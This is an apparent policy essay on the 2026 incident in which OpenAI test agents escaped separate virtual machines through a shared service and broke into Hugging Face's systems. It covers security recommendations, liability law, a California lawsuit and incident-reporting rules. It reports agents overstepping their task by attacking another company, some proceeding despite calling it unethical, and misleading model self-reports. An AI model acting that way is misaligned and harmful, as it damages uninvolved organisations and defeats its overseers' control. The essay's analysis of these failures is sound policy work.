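In early 2026, NIST asked the public for advice on securing AI agents as part of its work on standards for them. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most frequent recommendation was to combine least privilege with isolation and controls that operate while the agent is running. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wanted each agent to have its own virtual computer rather than the usual alternative, a container, which is lighter but shares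 the core of one operating system with other containers. Cognition's technical point is sound, but OpenAI's agents were in separate virtual computers and got out through a service they all used. Several respondents considered constant monitoring essential but immature.

Companies have deployed agents well before putting these responses in place. In an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey, cited by TechInformed, 82 percent of enterprises had AI agents on their systems that they had not known about, and 65 percent reported an incident involving agents in the previous year. Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' identities, commissioned the survey, and "incident" can cover almost anything, so the figures are best read as a sign that many companies have no registry to check against. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, quotes security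 executives who say that businesses can no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards are enough. These executives also sell security, but their advice implies that customers must change the defaults themselves, which most owners of Windows computers and cameras never did.

A law could shift responsibility for secure settings back to the makers, as laws did with factory passwords. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings for software from December 2027, which should cover at least some agents. But bad permissions are harder to define in law than bad passwords, because the same access may be reckless in one office and necessary in another.

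### Liability

Morris was tried for something he had chosen to do, and the judges held that the government had to prove he meant to enter other people's computers, but not that he meant to damage them. Nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. A person who sends an agent to break into a company is in much the same position as Morris, even if the agent picks the method. But if the operator set a legitimate task and the agent picked the victim, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits badly, because its main offences still depend on what a person intended or knew. The act doesn't give victims an easy claim against the developer either, because a sentence Congress added in 2001 rules out suits under it for negligent software design.

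It makes more sense to ask what the people in charge knew and what they did about it than to look for intention in the agent. The Cornell commission took a similar approach when it blamed Morris for "reckless disregard" of the consequences without deciding that he had wanted them. Some of OpenAI's agents described the attack as unethical while others went ahead, which in a human group would suggest that the participants had reason to know better. But this evidence consists of what models wrote about themselves, and the same kind of evidence misled Anthropic about its own incidents. Courts also cannot fine a model or put it on probation.

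California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Foreseeability depends on what a careful company would have expected, so the state does not need to show that anyone wanted the break-in. OpenAI's own report is awkward for its defence, because staff had warnings from May onwards and still resumed the tests in July. OpenAI can answer that a message board and a leaky test are very different from an attack on another company. That answer is a stronger defence on foreseeability than on whether the safeguards were adequate.

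Since January 2026, another California law, Assembly Bill 316, has barred a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The law refers to harm to the plaintiff, so it may matter more in a victim's lawsuit than in the state's own case.

Suits like this could influence AI companies more than Morris's conviction influenced worm writers, because courts can reach the companies' offices and money. The suits will not deter someone who runs a downloaded model from an unknown address. They may also make other companies more cautious about what they publish, which is one reason to make some reports mandatory.

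| Law | Who must report | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Mainly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Similar to California |
| EU, AI Act, duty since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Serious harm, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code |
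| US, critical infrastructure law of 2022, rule pending | Organisations that suffer an attack | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Substantial cyber incidents |

In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that CISA had missed its legal deadline for the federal rule and expected to finish it by September. On 28 September, Poireault (2026) wrote that key details were still uncertain.

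Most of what happened in July falls outside California's definition, since nobody died or was injured. One clause might apply, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In Europe, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption may cover most of the July activity, which came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

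The reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. OpenAI announced its role the day after it made the connection, well within all of them. But making the connection had taken nine days, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Reporting deadlines don't speed up discovery, but keeping good records and having someone review them does, so the agencies' practices on monitoring and evidence are more valuable than their place in the middle of the list suggests.

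In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to a public purpose, and California's 15-day deadline shows why. If the purpose is to warn the next victim, 15 days is far too slow against agents that scan thousands of targets in a run. If it is to learn which safeguards failed, 15 days may be too soon, since Anthropic needed more than a month to correct its own account. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish an anonymised summary once a year. That summary may help legislators, but it won't meet the need of CERT's callers, who wanted to know what to do that night.

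Warnings can also create responsibilities for those who receive them. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Zurier that some organisations may be uncomfortable with government alerts, because after receiving one "they may have to answer for what they did in response". Code Red's victims could say that they had not known, which will be harder for a hospital that has read CISA's alert and left its permissions unchanged.

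### Cheap warnings

FAI argues that people should welcome accidents like July's. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote in 1984 that some systems are so complex that accidents will happen even under flawless management. Perrow thought that society might have to redesign or abandon such technologies. FAI replies that an accident can do less harm than starting again. It argues that the Morris worm was worth the damage because a domestic accident, with motives that investigators could work out, prepared the country for deliberate attacks. It worries that if lawmakers respond by banning some kinds of experiment, they will slow progress without making anyone safer.

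Some of this is persuasive. The Morris worm did lead to CERT, and the October practices would probably not exist without the summer's break-ins. But the July accident was a weak test of Perrow's theory that accidents happen even under flawless management, because OpenAI's management had clear flaws. The accident also did real harm to some of those involved, and was minor mainly for people who were not. Hugging Face had not agreed to any of it, and lost a weekend and a good deal of staff time.

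A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI had two warnings in the weeks before July, both less harmful than the one it finally acted on. The Christmas greeting of 1987 was also a warning that did little harm, and so, in a way, was each of the hundreds of programming mistakes that Spafford counted after 1988. But people can welcome an accident as minor only once they know how it ended. On the Thursday of the Morris worm, for example, administrators feared that it was quietly altering their files.

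FAI does not think CERT's history is a good timetable. The work begun in 1988 took until about 2005 to finish, and FAI doubts that there will be two decades to do it this time. Written guidance has come much faster. The October practices appeared less than three months after OpenAI's announcement, while the internet's engineers took nine and a half years to publish what they expected of a response team. Building enough trust for strangers to act on each other's messages took longest after 1988, and nothing published in 2026 shows that this has become quicker.

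Some of that older work is reusable, including FIRST, the CVE list and the habit of signing messages, and US policy is to build on it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) cites a federal plan to add AI to existing incident response doctrine instead of creating a separate one. That could save years, provided that AI companies join groups whose members mostly know networks and have never had to read a model's reasoning.

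The agencies also recommend drills. These were slow to follow the 1988 worm, but AI companies and the organisations their agents might reach could hold one now, without waiting for another accident. They could time how long a company takes to recognise that an agent on another organisation's server is its own.
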